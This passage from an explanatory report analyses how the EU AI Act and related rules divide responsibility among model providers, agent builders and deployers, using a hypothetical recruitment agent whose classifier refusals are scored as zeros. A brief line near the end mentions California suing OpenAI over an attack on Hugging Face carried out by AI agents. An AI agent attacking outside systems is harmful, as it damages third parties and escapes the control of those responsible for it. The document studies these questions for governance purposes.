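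Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writing on human oversight often doesn't specify who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the Act does require overseers to have competence and authority. But a competent recruiter who reads only the 50 highest-ranked applications won't see a good candidate whom the agent ranked at the bottom.

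Checking a sample of the rejected applications would work much better. Suppose the agent has wrongly rejected 60 of the other 1,950 candidates. If the recruiter reads 100 of those applications at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − 60/1,950)¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. Reading them takes five hours at three minutes each. The Ghent company could put this step in its instructions, which the laboratory would have to follow.

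The agent's logs should record which model scored each application and whether it refused. If a candidate complains three months later, the model provider may have deleted its copy of the traffic or, under zero data retention, never had one. The agent's logs may then be the only evidence of what happened.

### When a customer becomes the builder

The laboratory could take on the builder's duties by accident. Suppose it also has a general office assistant that summarises documents, and a manager connects it to the hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry group Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses almost the same example of a change that creates a new use case. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. The laboratory would then need its own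 risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, even though nobody wrote any code.

The same rule applies to a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

The assistant's original maker must help the new provider. The July amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the maker does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Most makers will presumably add that restriction to their terms, since doing so has no downside for them.

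Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a disclaimer alone would not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the maker's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its assistant with a picture of ranked CVs couldn't avoid the category just by adding a disclaimer.

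The EU AI Act assigns a role to a company that builds its own system. *Mind The Gap* (2026) therefore overstates the problem in arguing that the line between provider and deployer collapses when a deployer puts an open-weight model in an agent loop and connects it to a live database. The practical difficulty is that a company can now do this in an afternoon and may not realize that it has taken on a manufacturer's duties.

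### Who answers when the model changes

Suppose the high-risk rules are in force and the model provider updates its biology classifier. The classifier now blocks job applications that mention work with dangerous viruses, which is ordinary experience for a medical laboratory technician. The API reports each refusal, but the Ghent company's framework records a missing score as zero. Sixty qualified candidates fall to the bottom of the list, and the laboratory rejects them.

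The laboratory is responsible to the candidates because it made the hiring decision. It must explain the agent's role if they ask, and an authority could find the laboratory's oversight inadequate if nobody looked at any rejected applications. The candidates may still get no compensation. People who have worked with viruses aren't a protected group, so equality law probably doesn't help them.

The Ghent company answers to the national authority for the agent. The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and a framework that turns a refusal into a score of zero does not meet that requirement. Holding the company responsible seems fair, because it could have marked those applications as unscored and sent them to a person. The company also has to correct the fault and may have to report it as a serious incident.

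The model provider is probably not responsible under the Act for the 60 rejections. It must keep its documentation up to date, but the documentation doesn't have to cover classifiers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the boundary between a model and a system is unclear, so a classifier that runs separately might not count as part of the model. The model provider may also have tightened the filter to reduce biological risk, as Article 55 requires.

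Responsibility shifts if the model provider retires the model and the Ghent company picks a replacement. Suppose the new model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, which affects more women than men. The laboratory could face discrimination claims. The Ghent company has a weaker excuse than before, because it chose the new model and could have compared the two on old applications before switching.

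Replacing the model may also count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. The Act's definition excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment, so the company would be wise to assess the agent on two models from the start. If the company began selling the agent before December 2027, replacing the model might also count as a significant design change and end the agent's exemption. The company would then have to meet all the high-risk duties, even if it changed models only because its supplier had retired the old one. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

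Two regulators may have to investigate, because a national authority supervises the recruitment agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If the model provider had built the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Builders can also complain to the AI Office directly. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the AI Office can evaluate models, demand corrective measures and impose sanctions.

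The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, adds little protection for job candidates. It makes software producers liable for defects without proof of fault, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this extends to makers of defective components. This could help someone whose private data was destroyed by the invoice agent, but people can't claim compensation under the directive for discrimination or a lost job opportunity alone.

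### The builder's missing information

The European Commission says the Act already covers agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help put it in the systemic-risk group. The Commission calls these views preliminary and has invited bids for help testing the safety of agents. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, expressed much the same view in April, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

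The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology, but only in a set of codes for the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Builders of recruitment systems assess their own products, so the listing won't affect the Ghent company.

Gardhouse and colleagues are less confident that the existing categories fit. They argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of roles, and that agents strain all three assumptions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) partly explains why. The developer and customer of a single-purpose system often create it together, so both know what it is for, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model does most of its work before knowing who will build on the model.

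The main criticism is that the builder's duties depend on facts only the model provider knows. The Ghent company must manage the agent's risks, but it can't inspect the model's weights, its full training data or the rules behind its classifiers. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a company shouldn't be responsible for layers it can't control merely because it is recorded as the owner of the finished product.

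Model providers lack information too. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers can't foresee every risk that appears once a model runs with particular tools in a particular workplace. For example, the American model provider can't know that the Ghent company turns refusals into zeros.

Defenders of the Act can reply that contracts and documentation close the gap. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The July amendment added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule gives a 12-person company more leverage than it would have had alone.

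The builder can also learn a lot without seeing inside the model. The Ghent company could keep 500 test applications and run them every week. If each takes 5,000 tokens, the input for a run on Fable 5.2 would cost about $20. A test set with enough applications that mention laboratory experience would have revealed the new refusals within a week.

The reply is convincing for facts that rarely change, such as what data went into the model, but weaker for sudden changes. A model provider with many thousands of customers will probably offer them all the same standard agreement, and the Ghent company lacks the bargaining power to get a better one. The duty to make an agreement also starts only in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules. A contract can require the model provider to repay the Ghent company for a fine, but the company is still responsible to the authority.

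Open-weight models fit this arrangement badly. The Act exempts free and open-source tools from the duty to make a written agreement, but it does not exempt general-purpose models, even when they are open-source. It is hard to see how a model's maker could sign agreements with companies that have downloaded the model without telling anyone.

The Commission could fix part of the problem without a new law, because it has the power to update the annex that lists what builders must receive. It could require any model provider that changes a safety classifier to notify builders, giving only the classifier's category and the date of the change. Attackers would learn very little from a notice that the biology classifier had changed on Monday, but the Ghent company would have a reason to rerun its tests that day.

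### Usage policies and California's law

Model providers also pass duties to operators through their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats hiring tools as a high-risk use and requires review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI is involved, but only for consumer products. The Ghent company sells to businesses, so it might fall outside that rule.

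These policies resemble the Act's rule on human oversight but protect different people. A model provider can enforce its policy within days by closing the Ghent company's account, whereas a rejected candidate can't enforce it at all. The policies also impose duties only on the customer and don't oblige the model provider to explain its filters or announce changes to them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, instead puts its duties on the companies that train the most advanced models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state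 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers.

A small company that builds a recruitment agent has no duties under this law. It doesn't have to answer for a model it can't inspect, but the law also gives it no right to information from the model provider. The law doesn't help rejected candidates either. They would have to rely on California's employment discrimination rules, which have expressly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025.

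California is also suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a test of whether laws written for people can address harm that agents have already caused. OpenAI ran both the model and the agents, so the case may not settle how a court would divide responsibility between a model provider and a separate company that builds an agent on the model.
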